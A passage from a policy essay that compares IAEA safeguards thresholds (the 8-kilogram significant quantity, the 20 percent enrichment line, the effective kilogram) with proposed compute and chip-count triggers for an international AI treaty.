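People also disagree about how large an explosion the standard should prevent. According to Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal*, in 2021 the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a research group in Washington, called the IAEA's values "dangerously obsolete" because they reflected weapon designs from the Second World War. The group commissioned a simulation of a much smaller bomb in five Middle Eastern cities and found that it could still kill tens of thousands. The IAEA's definition refers to "a nuclear explosive device" without setting a minimum size, so NPEC's reading fits the wording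 better than one limited to bombs like those of 1945.

### Where else the money could go

Cost was a major reason the United States did not press for a lower significant quantity, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Member states had kept the safeguards budget almost level after inflation since 1985, while the number of countries and plants to inspect grew.

Better inspections would have cost little by the standards of government spending. In 1994, $18.9 million of the regular American contribution went to safeguards, so doubling the safeguards budget at the same share would have cost the United States about another $19 million a year. But many IAEA members would have resisted any increase in safeguards spending without a matching increase in the agency's technical assistance, which helps them use nuclear technology.

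The Office of Technology Assessment also doubted that lowering the figure was the best use of new money. Doing so would mostly lead to more checking of declared plants in the countries with the largest civil programmes, whereas Iraq's most serious violation was building secret plants. The office thought it more important to meet the existing timeliness goals everywhere than to adopt stricter ones.

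Later experience supports that doubt. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) found that the agency appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals in all four of the best-known recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, yet it detected the violation in only one, North Korea.

The amount of material under IAEA safeguards, counted in significant quantities, rose fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of inspection days stayed roughly constant. In 2021 the agency had 226,116 significant quantities under safeguards at 1,334 facilities and other locations, and its staff spent 14,649 days in the field. Halving the value of every significant quantity would double the count without any change in the amount of material, and the agency would have to recalculate its old totals to compare them with new ones.

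Governments have also pushed for fewer inspections. James Larrimore, who helped write the agency's inspection criteria, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that states with large nuclear programmes felt over-inspected in the 1990s. In 2009 he proposed changing several of the agency's technical settings, including the timeliness goal for low-enriched uranium and the definitions of some types of plutonium and natural uranium. He says those suggestions "could still be taken up".

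### The later reviews

In a 2016 journal article that Moore cites, Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the IAEA's significant quantities for different materials with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the IAEA might be regulating some materials too loosely and others too tightly. Correcting both problems could reduce inspection effort for some materials while increasing it for others, so governments might accept it more easily than an eightfold cut for every direct-use material.

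NPEC's director, Henry Sokolski, wanted the values cut by more than half and inspections made at least twice as frequent. He acknowledged that this would be expensive and that states that already resented inspections would resist. The IAEA's head of media, Fredrik Dahl, replied that the agency could detect diversions of less than one significant quantity in good time, citing its measures under comprehensive safeguards agreements and, where it applied, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Sokolski answered that Iran had not brought the protocol into force. Cochran told Al Jazeera that he still supported his original proposal.

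Dahl's reply was similar to Pellaud's 27 years earlier. Neither gave the probability of detecting a loss of, say, 4 kilograms, so an outsider cannot tell how much protection the agency provides below 8 kilograms.

Sokolski (2025), in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, again called the significant quantities "overly generous". According to a chart in his presentation, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from 20 tonnes in 1984 to 420 tonnes in 2019, while the verification budget only slightly more than doubled, from about $70 million to $160 million.

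He also proposed tolerating more false alarms than the usual 5 percent. This would let inspectors look for smaller losses without better instruments, but the gain would be limited. Suppose the errors in a plant's accounts follow a bell curve, and its measurements are just good enough to detect an 8-kilogram loss 90 percent of the time with a 5 percent false alarm rate. Doubling the false alarm rate to 10 percent would lower the detectable loss to about 7 kilograms. To detect a loss of 4 kilograms, inspectors would have to accept a false alarm rate of about 43 percent, or the operator would have to halve the measurement error with better instruments, which cost money, as Meigs had said.

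### Would half the quantity mean twice the inspections?

In the IAEA glossary passages that Cochran quotes, the timeliness goal for separated plutonium is one month, whatever the significant quantity. Moore's estimate that a significant quantity of 4 kilograms of plutonium would require inspections about twice as often therefore does not generally follow from the IAEA's definitions.

| Site | With 8 kg | With 4 kg | Effect on frequency |
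|---|---|---|---|
| Store with 200 kg of separated plutonium | Monthly goal | Monthly goal, larger samples | None |
| Laboratory with 6 kg | Less than one significant quantity | One and a half significant quantities | Probably more visits |
| The NRDC's imaginary fuel plant | Clean-out after 5 years 4 months | Clean-out after 2 years 8 months | Twice as many clean-outs |

Visits would probably increase most at small sites. The Office of Technology Assessment expected more frequent inspections at "several small facilities" in states that did not yet have one significant quantity. If inspectors visited such a site monthly instead of yearly, visits there would increase twelvefold, but this would happen at only a few sites.

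Moore is right that halving the significant quantity doubles the number of inspections where material, or uncertainty about it, builds up at a steady rate. He describes the aim as inspecting often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between inspections. A plant that can produce at most 1 kilogram a month would therefore need an inspection every eight months under the current value and every four months under half of it. At a store that already holds 200 kilograms, the amount someone could take does not depend on how long they wait.

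A lower value could also affect the timeliness goals indirectly. Cochran notes that a large cut could change the estimated conversion times, presumably because a state would have less material to process. He gives no new estimates, and some steps, such as setting up equipment, would take about as long for 4 kilograms as for 8.

Kyd's estimate of a doubled budget and Moore's of a doubled frequency are therefore rough estimates of a real cost. The IAEA could replace them with a calculation for each type of facility, to show governments what a value of 6 or 4 kilograms would cost.

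### A technical estimate and a budget decision

The 8-kilogram figure began as a technical estimate of what a state would need for its first bomb. By 1994 it was also a budget decision, since both Kyd and Pellaud gave cost as a reason for keeping it. The critics were right that the estimate is too high, at least since the US government acknowledged that 4 kilograms can be enough. But they did not show that lowering it would prevent more bombs than spending the same money on searching for secret plants.

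The IAEA's glossary definition mentions that the 8-kilogram figure allows for manufacturing losses, but not that cost influenced the decision to keep it. Critics could therefore present the figure as a mistake about how much material a bomb needs, and the agency had to defend it with reasons missing from its own definition.

The definition also leaves it unclear whether the figure is a planning aid or a test that safeguards can fail. The agency accepted it as a planning aid. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts that the analyst Marvin Miller thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance criteria, partly to keep international safeguards credible. Missing a goal is much more serious on Miller's reading than on the agency's.

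Drafters of a compute trigger could avoid this confusion by publishing the technical estimate and the budget decision separately. Suppose their experts think a skilled developer could train a dangerous model with 3 × 10^24 operations, but the inspectorate can only afford to check runs above 10^25. The treaty body could set the trigger at 10^25 and publish both numbers, with its assumptions about developers' skill and the cost of inspecting smaller runs. If the inspectorate's budget later grew, governments would know which runs to add. If better training methods lowered the experts' estimate, governments would know that the gap between the estimate and the trigger had widened, even if the inspectorate could not yet afford to check the runs in between.

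Some of the evidence would have to stay secret. Governments long classified the minimum amounts of plutonium needed for a bomb, and AI companies guard the details of their training methods. A treaty body could still publish the estimate, its date and its main assumptions while a smaller group of experts examined the secret evidence. Similarly, the US government released the 4-kilogram figure in 1994 without the weapon designs behind it.

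## The 20 percent enrichment line

### What changes at 20 percent

At 20 percent enrichment, uranium moves from the IAEA's indirect-use class to its direct-use class, and the significant quantity drops from 75 to 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Reactor developers call uranium from 10 to just under 20 percent high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU).

| | 19.75 percent | 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA class | Low-enriched, indirect-use | Highly enriched, direct-use |
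| Uranium that contains one significant quantity | 380 kg | 125 kg |
| Significant quantities in a tonne of uranium | 2.6 | 8 |
| Conversion time, unirradiated compounds | 3–12 months | 1–3 weeks |
| Strictest security category | II: detect a theft early | I: prevent a theft |

A tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent contains only 2.5 kilograms less uranium-235 than a tonne enriched to 20 percent. The physics doesn't change suddenly between those levels, so officials had to decide where to put the line.

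### A limit for exported research reactors

President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 that the nuclear powers share material for peaceful uses, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. In 1954 the US National Security Council recommended helping other countries build small research reactors, as long as their fuel was not of weapons quality. No one had officially defined weapons quality. Lawrence Hafstad, the head of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a definition in the commission's draft report *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*.

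Hafstad relied on information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He considered uranium enriched up to 10 percent safe in any amount. Between 10 and 20 percent, he recommended capping the total any one country could hold. The cap shrank as enrichment rose, from 100 kilograms of uranium at 10 percent to 31 kilograms at 20 percent, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials article *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*. Even within the cap, Hafstad thought one small weapon was possible in theory, though it would take "the utmost ingenuity".

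Hafstad set the limit as high as 20 percent because of cost. American research reactors mostly ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent. Converting one to 20 percent would require only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235, whereas converting it to 10 percent might require two or three times as much, along with a higher, more expensive power level. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, conclude that Hafstad chose 20 percent to preserve reactor performance and limit cost, and added the cap on quantity to offset the extra risk. The 20 percent figure was therefore considered acceptable only with that cap.

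### How the cap disappeared

Hafstad expected most buyers to want very low-power reactors, which could run on 10 percent fuel if necessary. But American companies sold several larger ones, and many customers asked for the maximum enrichment. A typical larger reactor held 20 to 30 kilograms of 20 percent uranium in its core. The first refuelling could take a country over the cap, because the spent fuel stayed on site. Germany and Japan, which were building more than one research facility, would have exceeded it quickly.

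In 1958 the United States also gave up the 20 percent limit and began exporting weapon-grade uranium. A cap calculated by Hafstad's method would have allowed too little of this fuel to run any large research reactor. Brown and Glaser recount that most existing reactors switched to it and that the United States had exported almost 18 tonnes by 1978. The Soviet Union exported reactors with similar fuel, and both governments used reactor exports to strengthen alliances.

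American security rules also dropped the quantity condition. After a study in the mid-1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission exempted uranium enriched below 20 percent, in any amount, from its domestic requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over civil regulation, used the same line in a 1979 rule on physical protection. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) say in *Science* that the reasons are unclear because the details are still classified. They suggest that regulators saw little danger in the small amounts at research reactors and thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The commission's advisers also expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel, which would have made HALEU a minor concern.

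That expectation proved wrong, but the exemption remained. Carson Mark, the former Los Alamos design chief who later opposed lowering the significant quantity, told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent could be used in weapons, according to Kemp and colleagues.

### The revival after 1974 and the American cable

India's 1974 test made governments more worried about the fuel they had exported. The 20 percent limit returned for new research reactors, and in 1978 the United States started a programme to develop replacement fuels enriched below that level. Officials did not consider restoring the cap for each country. By 1980 an international fuel-cycle study was describing enrichment of 20 percent or less as "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use, a much stronger claim than Hafstad had made.

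Some American officials still wanted a lower line. *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles as Detailed in State Cable* (Shea and Smith, 1978), a declassified NRC paper, reproduces a State Department cable of 23 October 1977 on goals for IAEA inspections. The US arms control agency had supplied most of the figures. The cable put the boundary between high and low enrichment at 10 percent, with goals of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 above it and 75 below. One significant quantity of uranium enriched to 15 percent would then have been 167 kilograms of uranium instead of 500. The State Department was prepared to accept 20 percent, but it opposed an intermediate category.

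NRC staff objected that the cable gave no reason for departing from the 20 percent figure in domestic rules, and they wanted the United States to argue for that figure unless someone gave a reason to change it. They also thought the 75-kilogram figure was too strict for low-enriched uranium, because no amount of it could be used directly in a weapon. Los Alamos had supported that claim in 1954 for uranium enriched to 10 percent, but the staff defined low-enriched uranium as going up to 20 percent.

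Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and one of Kemp's co-authors, publicized the document in November 2025. He argued that it showed an urgent need for an international review of reactors that use HALEU, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter (2025). The paper is good evidence that officials disagreed about the line, but weaker evidence that 10 percent was right, since Shea and Smith report that no formal study or analysis lay behind the cable's criteria. The staff's case for 20 percent rested mainly on consistency with existing rules.

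The cable also came too late for the September meeting of SAGSI, the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards, for which officials had intended it. According to a passage from Lyman's article that Moore quotes, the IAEA used 20 percent in its first safeguards glossary in 1980. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counted as indirect-use material, no matter how much of it a country held.

### Why designers choose 19.75 percent

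Many newer reactor designs need uranium enriched beyond the usual 3 to 5 percent, especially very small reactors, which use neutrons inefficiently. According to Kemp and colleagues, most designers of HALEU reactors favour 19.75 percent, because extra uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design. Enriching slightly further, to 20 percent, would gain them very little and would class the fuel as highly enriched, which brings stricter security and much greater political resistance.

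Designers have little regulatory reason to stay well below 20 percent. The security categories treat 12 percent and 19.75 percent uranium alike, so a company that can manage with 12 percent may still choose 19.75 percent for a smaller core or longer intervals between refuellings. The line does keep some designs from using higher enrichment. Converted research reactors also typically use 19.75 percent fuel, and many of them used to run on weapon-grade fuel.

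The quantities have changed far more than the enrichment. Many planned power reactors would each need hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HALEU. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry lobby, asked the US government to make more than a hundred tonnes a year available by the late 2020s. Congress has since provided billions of dollars for HALEU reactors and fuel production. *How robust is HALEU from a nonproliferation perspective?* (Prasad, 2024) lists TerraPower, X-energy, Kairos and Oklo among the companies pursuing the fuel.

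In May 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced that it had moved 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from Japan to the United States (Salem, 2026, *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment*). The shipment was 17 to 55 times Hafstad's cap for a whole country, depending on its enrichment.

### The dispute over a lower limit

Kemp and colleagues estimate that uranium enriched above about 12 percent, well below the 20 percent line, could be used in a practical weapon, and that a single power reactor might hold enough for one. They warn that a country with a stock of such fuel could be days from a bomb. IAEA planning allows 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched below 20 percent. If they are right, yearly inspection goals are too slow for a large store of HALEU.

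They propose limiting power-reactor fuel to 10 to 12 percent enrichment, which they say would let many designs go ahead at modest extra cost. They want large quantities of any fuel enriched beyond that limit to have the same protection as weapons-usable uranium. They also ask for a new study by the US weapons laboratories. Because the Department of Energy both funds HALEU and oversees the laboratories, they want independent experts with security clearances to review the study.

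The American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, rejected the proposal in an open letter in September 2024. ANS pointed to more than 60 years of HALEU use in research reactors without evidence of attempted diversion. It also argued that making a weapon from reactor fuel would be highly complex, and impossible with some fuel types. It objected that the proposal called for a study while already naming the limit the study should produce, and that the United States should not change an international definition by itself.

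The research-reactor record is weak evidence about the new reactors, because most of it comes from sites with far less fuel. The objection to acting alone is stronger. If only American companies had to stay below 12 percent, foreign suppliers could sell 19.75 percent fuel to the same customers, and the United States might lose influence over how those customers protect the fuel. Kemp and colleagues worry instead that other countries will treat American use of HALEU as permission to make and stockpile their own.

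Outsiders cannot settle the technical disagreement, because much of the evidence is classified. The authors replied to the society in *Nuclear News* magazine in November 2024. Jill Hruby, the head of NNSA, wrote in a letter that the original article, the rebuttal and the reply all recommended that the agency evaluate the risk (NNSA 2025). She wrote that the agency had regularly evaluated it with its laboratories and was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies.

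Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reported that parts of the nuclear industry resisted an independent study. Hruby's letter came less than three weeks before a change of administration. IPFM thought the study would still go forward, but no committee or report appears to have been publicly announced by late 2026, and it is unclear whether NNSA still plans the study. The government has meanwhile kept distributing the fuel. Its third round of allocations, in July 2026, included uranium for a NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026).

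Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, suggests a rule that would leave the 20 percent line in place. HALEU containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235 would get protection similar to Category I, the strictest level. At 19.75 percent enrichment, that is about 100 kilograms of uranium. The rule would bring back a condition on quantity, looser than Hafstad's, but it would govern how well a site must guard its fuel rather than how much a country may own. Companies could keep their designs but would have to pay for more security.

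### Training runs just below a compute figure

If all of an AI treaty's duties began at 10^26 operations, a developer could avoid them by planning a run of 9.9 × 10^25, which would use 1 percent less computing and probably produce almost the same model. Chip makers have already designed products to fit just under export limits. Inspectors would also find a compute figure harder to check than an enrichment level, because an estimate of training compute can easily be wrong by more than 1 percent.

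Some clustering just below the line would be acceptable if it kept developers from training larger models. Clustering would be a problem if governments assumed that everything under the line was harmless, as they came to do with 19.75 percent uranium. Drafters could increase the duties in steps as training compute rises, for example with a short report at 10^25 operations, safety tests at 3 × 10^25 and inspections at 10^26. A developer would then gain less by staying just under any one threshold.

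The lost cap points to another weakness, which is that a limit on each run may work only if developers carry out few runs. Suppose drafters exempt runs below 10^26 because they expect each developer to make one or two large runs a year. A developer that later made 50 runs of 9 × 10^25 would use 45 times the trigger amount in total, though no single run would reach it. It could train many specialised models this way and combine them in one product.

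A limit on each developer's yearly total would cover this case, but governments might drop it if it hindered business, as the United States did with the cap on research-reactor fuel. Hafstad's memo was secret, so few of the people who later relied on 20 percent could have known that he had attached a condition to it. Treaty drafters could put the threshold for a single run and the yearly limit in the same article, and state that the exemption for smaller runs ends if governments remove the yearly limit.

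## The effective kilogram and a common unit for AI chips

### The formula

The significant quantity for uranium changes abruptly at 20 percent enrichment. The IAEA also uses the effective kilogram (ekg), which hardly changes at that threshold. States accept the effective kilogram in their safeguards agreements, whereas the significant quantity is only a planning guideline. Paragraph 104 of the IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements* (INFCIRC/153), defines the effective kilogram by assigning each material a weighting factor.

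| Material | Effective kilograms per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 |
| Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more | Enrichment squared |
| Uranium above 0.5 and below 1 percent, including natural uranium | 0.0001 |
| Uranium at 0.5 percent or below; thorium | 0.00005 |

Enrichment in this formula is a fraction, so a kilogram of uranium enriched to 20 percent counts as 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 ekg. The US Department of Energy's online definition, *Effective Kilogram*, gives the example of 10 kilograms enriched to 3 percent, which come to 0.009 ekg. Uranium-233 counts towards enrichment along with uranium-235, so a kilogram of pure uranium-233 is 1 ekg, the same as a kilogram of plutonium.

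Multiplying the weight of the uranium by the square of its enrichment gives the same result as multiplying the weight of the uranium-235 by the enrichment. A kilogram of uranium-235 therefore counts as 0.9 effective kilograms in uranium enriched to 90 percent, but only 0.04 in reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, where it is mixed with 24 kilograms of uranium-238.

Below 1 percent enrichment, the formula uses fixed weights instead of squaring the enrichment. Natural uranium gets a weight of 0.0001, about twice what squaring would give. With these weights, 1 ekg is a round 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of thorium or of uranium at 0.5 percent enrichment or below. The IAEA had used the same tonnages in 1961 as minimum amounts for applying safeguards to material it supplied, so the drafters may have chosen the weights to match.

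### Why the enrichment is squared

The practice of squaring the enrichment predates the 1972 model agreement. An appendix to the IAEA's first set of safeguards rules, *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), calculates how much partly enriched uranium is equivalent to 200 grams of fully enriched uranium by dividing 0.2 kilograms by the square of the enrichment. The result is 5 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment and 20 kilograms at 10 percent. Neither the appendix nor the later definition gives a reason for squaring the enrichment.

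The likely reason is that diluted uranium is harder to use in a weapon than its uranium-235 content suggests. If only the uranium-235 mattered, the exponent would be 1. Hafstad's 1954 formula for research-reactor fuel, which Brown and Glaser reproduce, has an exponent of 1.7. They do not connect the formula with the IAEA's unit, so it is a guess that the two share an origin.

Critical masses suggest a similar exponent. *Significant Quantities Rant*, a blog post by non-proliferation specialists (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012), gives figures in which the critical mass rises by a factor of about 14 as enrichment falls by a factor of 4.5, from 90 to 20 percent. This implies an exponent of about 1.8, a steeper relationship than the post's own description of critical mass as roughly inversely proportional to enrichment.

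Rounding the exponent up to 2 makes the calculation easy to do by hand, but it gives low-enriched material less weight. With an exponent of 1.7, a kilogram of 4 percent uranium would count for about 2.6 times as much as it does now.

### What the unit decides

Reactors, fuel plants, enrichment plants and separate stores are "facilities" under the model agreement, however little nuclear material they hold. Any other place is a facility if it customarily uses more than 1 ekg. The state must give the IAEA design information for each facility, including the layout, the flow of material and the accounting procedures. A university laboratory that uses 900 grams of plutonium is below the threshold, so the state only has to provide the user's name and location and a general description of the use and the accounting.

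The state also has to announce exports of more than 1 ekg, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. Inspectors can then check and seal it, but they may not delay the shipment. Shipments to the same country within three months count together, so splitting an order within that period does not avoid the notice. Two shipments of 0.9 ekg would avoid it if they were sent four months apart or to different countries. The IAEA would still learn of them from the state's reports on changes in its stocks, which are due within 30 days of the end of each month. The gap in the advance notice rule does limited harm because the IAEA also receives these complete accounts.

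The limits on how much the agency may inspect also depend on this unit. A facility whose inventory and yearly throughput are both 5 ekg or less may receive at most one routine inspection a year. Above that, paragraph 80 sets a ceiling for each type of facility, in days of work by one inspector. A "man-year" is 300 such days. In the formulas below, E is the greater of the inventory and the yearly throughput, in effective kilograms.

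| Facility above 5 ekg | Yearly ceiling on routine inspection |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | One sixth of a man-year (50 days) |
| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E days, or 1.5 man-years (450 days) if that is more |
| Any other facility | One third of a man-year (100 days) plus 0.4 × E days |

A reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year has a throughput of 8,000 ekg, so its inspection ceiling is about 2,680 days. A plant that makes 500 tonnes of 4 percent reactor fuel a year has a throughput of 800 ekg and a ceiling of 420 days. The reprocessing plant's ceiling rises with the square root of throughput, so a plant four times as large would get only twice the inspection time, although the errors in its accounts would roughly quadruple. Under this square-root rule, the ceiling stays at 450 days for throughputs below 225 ekg.

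The IAEA must keep routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require, so it may do much less than the ceiling allows. Paragraph 81 lists criteria for setting the actual number, such as the form of the material and the quality of the state's accounting. *Application of Criteria in a Safeguards System*, by Avenhaus, Gupta and Kraemer, proposes working down from the ceiling by giving points for some of these criteria and weighting them. This makes the judgement easier to check, but somebody still has to choose the points.

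### Two units for the same material

The table shows how many effective kilograms there are in one significant quantity of each material.

| Material | One significant quantity | The same amount in ekg | Amount that makes 1 ekg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 | 1 kg |
| Uranium, 90 percent | 27.8 kg | 22.5 | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium, 20 percent | 125 kg | 5 | 25 kg |
| Uranium, 19.75 percent | 380 kg | 14.8 | 25.6 kg |
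| Uranium, 4 percent | 1,875 kg | 3 | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 | 10 tonnes |

The number in the third column varies from row to row because the two units measure different things. They can even rank two stocks in opposite order. For example, 16 kilograms of plutonium is 2 significant quantities and 16 effective kilograms, while 50 tonnes of natural uranium is 5 significant quantities and 5 effective kilograms.

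The two measures disagree most at 20 percent enrichment. A tonne of uranium goes from 39 ekg at 19.75 percent to 40 ekg at 20 percent, but from 2.6 to 8 significant quantities. Within the low-enriched class, the effective kilogram is more sensitive to enrichment. It gives a kilogram of uranium-235 almost five times as much weight at 19.75 percent as at 4 percent, whereas the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 at both levels.

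Inspectors can tolerate small errors in the effective kilogram's weightings because it limits the burden of inspection on the state, while the significant quantity sets the detection goal. If the weighting for a material is slightly wrong, the ceiling on inspection is a little too high or too low, but the amount of missing material that inspectors try to detect stays the same.

At small sites, however, the two units can lead to conflicting inspection schedules. A laboratory with 125 kilograms of unirradiated 20 percent enriched uranium has exactly one significant quantity, and under the IAEA's 2001 glossary inspectors aimed to detect its loss within a month. But the same stock is exactly 5 ekg, so the agreement allows only one routine inspection a year. The same limit of one inspection applies to a laboratory with 4.5 kilograms of plutonium, so lowering the significant quantity for plutonium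 to 4 kilograms, as some critics wanted, would not be enough to allow monthly routine inspections there.

People also make mistakes when converting between effective kilograms (ekg) and significant quantities. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues objected to claims that Iran's 100 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 20 percent, would be enough for four weapons, because it contained only 20 kilograms of uranium-235, or 0.8 of a significant quantity. They then recommended the effective kilogram for such estimates and compared Iran's 4 ekg with the significant quantity of 25 kilograms, which would give Iran about a sixth of a significant quantity. But the 25 kilograms refer to uranium-235, and one significant quantity of 20 percent uranium is only 5 ekg.

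They made the same conversion for 400 kilograms of uranium that the United States had removed from other countries. Assuming an average enrichment of 36 percent, they counted 52 ekg, or two significant quantities. At that enrichment, the uranium would have contained 144 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly six significant quantities.

### Sixteen H100s

AI researchers have their own common unit, the H100-equivalent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) uses it in a draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs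 between 10^22 and 10^24.

The coalition would enforce these limits by finding the world's AI chips and monitoring how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, a quantity that Scher and colleagues price at about $500,000 in 2025. The limit resembles the rule that a place becomes a nuclear facility above 1 ekg, but the consequence of exceeding it is much more serious. An owner with 17 H100s in an unmonitored building would be breaking the agreement, while a laboratory that exceeds 1 ekg gets more paperwork and possibly more visits.

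At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second. They would need five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the chip limit makes a secret run above the ban very slow. But they would reach 10^22 in about 18 days, and even a single H100 would reach it in less than ten months. The chip limit therefore cannot prevent small unapproved runs, and the coalition would have to rely on other means, such as the whistleblowers and interviews the draft provides for.

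### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

Drafters can count H100s directly, but for any other chip they have to decide which property determines how many H100s it counts as. The table uses Nvidia's specifications to compare three of its chips by arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read data from its memory.

| | H100 | H20 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | about 2,250 trillion |
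| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 | about 8 |
| H100-equivalents by arithmetic | 1 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| H100-equivalents by bandwidth | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Chips within a limit of 16, by arithmetic | 16 | 106 | 7 |
| Chips within a limit of 16, by bandwidth | 16 | 13 | 6 |

The B200 scores a little more than twice as high as an H100 on both measures. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under US export limits, scores about a seventh as high as an H100 on one measure and slightly higher on the other.

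Both figures for the H20 are correct, but they apply to different kinds of work. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^23 operations. At 40 percent of full speed, a thousand H100s would need 12 days and a thousand H20s 82 days. During training, a chip processes many tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed usually determines how long the job takes.

Using the finished model to answer users is called inference. When it answers a single user, the chip has to read all the parameters from memory for each new token. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on either chip. The H100 can read that much about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20 can answer faster. If a server answers many users together, each read serves all of them and arithmetic speed matters again, so bandwidth is also only a rough measure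 of inference performance.

If chips were weighted by arithmetic speed, an owner could keep 106 H20s without monitoring, and those chips would match about 127 H100s for single-user inference. Weighting by memory bandwidth would allow only 13 H20s, which would be needlessly strict about training because 13 H20s have the arithmetic speed of two H100s.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict training but let people keep using existing models, which is a reason to choose the arithmetic weight. But training now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and the developer adjusts it according to how good they are. If an owner used H20s to produce the answers and a few faster chips to adjust the model, an arithmetic total would understate what the site could do.

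### Number formats, connections and unusual chips

The H100 is fastest with 8-bit numbers and the B200 with 4-bit ones, which the H100 cannot use. If drafters compared each chip in its fastest format, a B200 would count as about 4.5 H100s instead of 2.3, and an owner could keep only three B200s. The US measure of total processing performance avoids this by counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, but this undervalues 8-bit operations if developers can train equally good models with them.

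The name "H100" is not precise enough either. Nvidia sold a version on a plug-in card that performs about 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 20 of those cards have less total computing power than 16 of the faster version. Nvidia's data sheets also list a figure twice as high for the same chip, which assumes that the chip can skip half of certain numbers because they are zero.

How chips are connected matters as much as how fast they are. Sixteen chips in two adjacent servers can easily train one model together, but the same chips in 16 offices would have to exchange results over the internet, which is much slower. Drafters could give poorly connected chips a lower weight, but an owner could install a better network after the count. The United States had a similar problem with its 2022 export rule, when Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips so that the rule no longer covered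 them. A safer rule would count every chip in a building at full weight and use network links only to decide whether two buildings belong to the same cluster.

Faster chips create a problem that nuclear inspectors never had, because a kilogram of plutonium is the same today as it was in 1972. If chips double in speed every two years, a single new chip will match 16 H100s by about 2030, eight years after the H100 came out. Owning two such chips outside a monitored facility would then be illegal, and they might cost far less than $500,000.

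Some chips do not fit the scale. Groq, an American company, built an inference chip with only 230 megabytes of memory, which it can read at about 80 terabytes per second. The chip equals about a fifth of an H100 in arithmetic speed but 24 H100s in memory bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, one chip would exceed the limit of 16, even though an owner would need more than 300 of them to hold the 70-billion-parameter model.

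Unlike the export cut-offs, a sliding weight gives designers little reason to aim just below a particular figure, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip that is 1 percent slower counts for only 1 percent less. Designers would still have a reason to improve whatever the formula leaves out, and any formula that ignores memory would undercount a chip like the H20.

### What belongs in the treaty text

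A treaty formula needs to be easy to copy accurately. East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), printed all four parts of the effective-kilogram formula correctly in the country's safeguards agreement. The US Department of Energy's online definition left out the multiplier for depleted uranium, so a reader would not know how much the material counts for. A list of weights for hundreds of chips, with new ones added every year, would be much harder to reproduce without mistakes.

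The treaty itself should contain a short rule that defines one unit as a stated number of operations per second at a stated bit length, so that the unit does not depend on a product name. The count should exclude operations that a chip skips because a value is zero. The rule also has to specify which chips count together, including spare chips in storage and chips that one owner keeps at several sites. These choices determine who has to accept inspection, and governments are unlikely to leave them to experts.

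Governments would also have to choose whether to use one total or two for each site. With two, a site would report its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth separately, each with its own limit. A site over the arithmetic limit could be monitored for training, and a site over the bandwidth limit could be required to report how many copies of a model it can run. Drafters would need to check the two limits against each other, because the limits could otherwise conflict, as the IAEA's two units do at small laboratories.

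A technical body could keep the list of chips and their weights, choose the tests, and decide how to treat new number formats or a design like Groq's. Until the body listed a new chip, the owner could count it at the highest speed in the maker's specifications, converted to the treaty's bit length. This would give makers a reason to send the body accurate test results before the chip went on sale.

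## Can a quantity of training compute be fixed in the same way?

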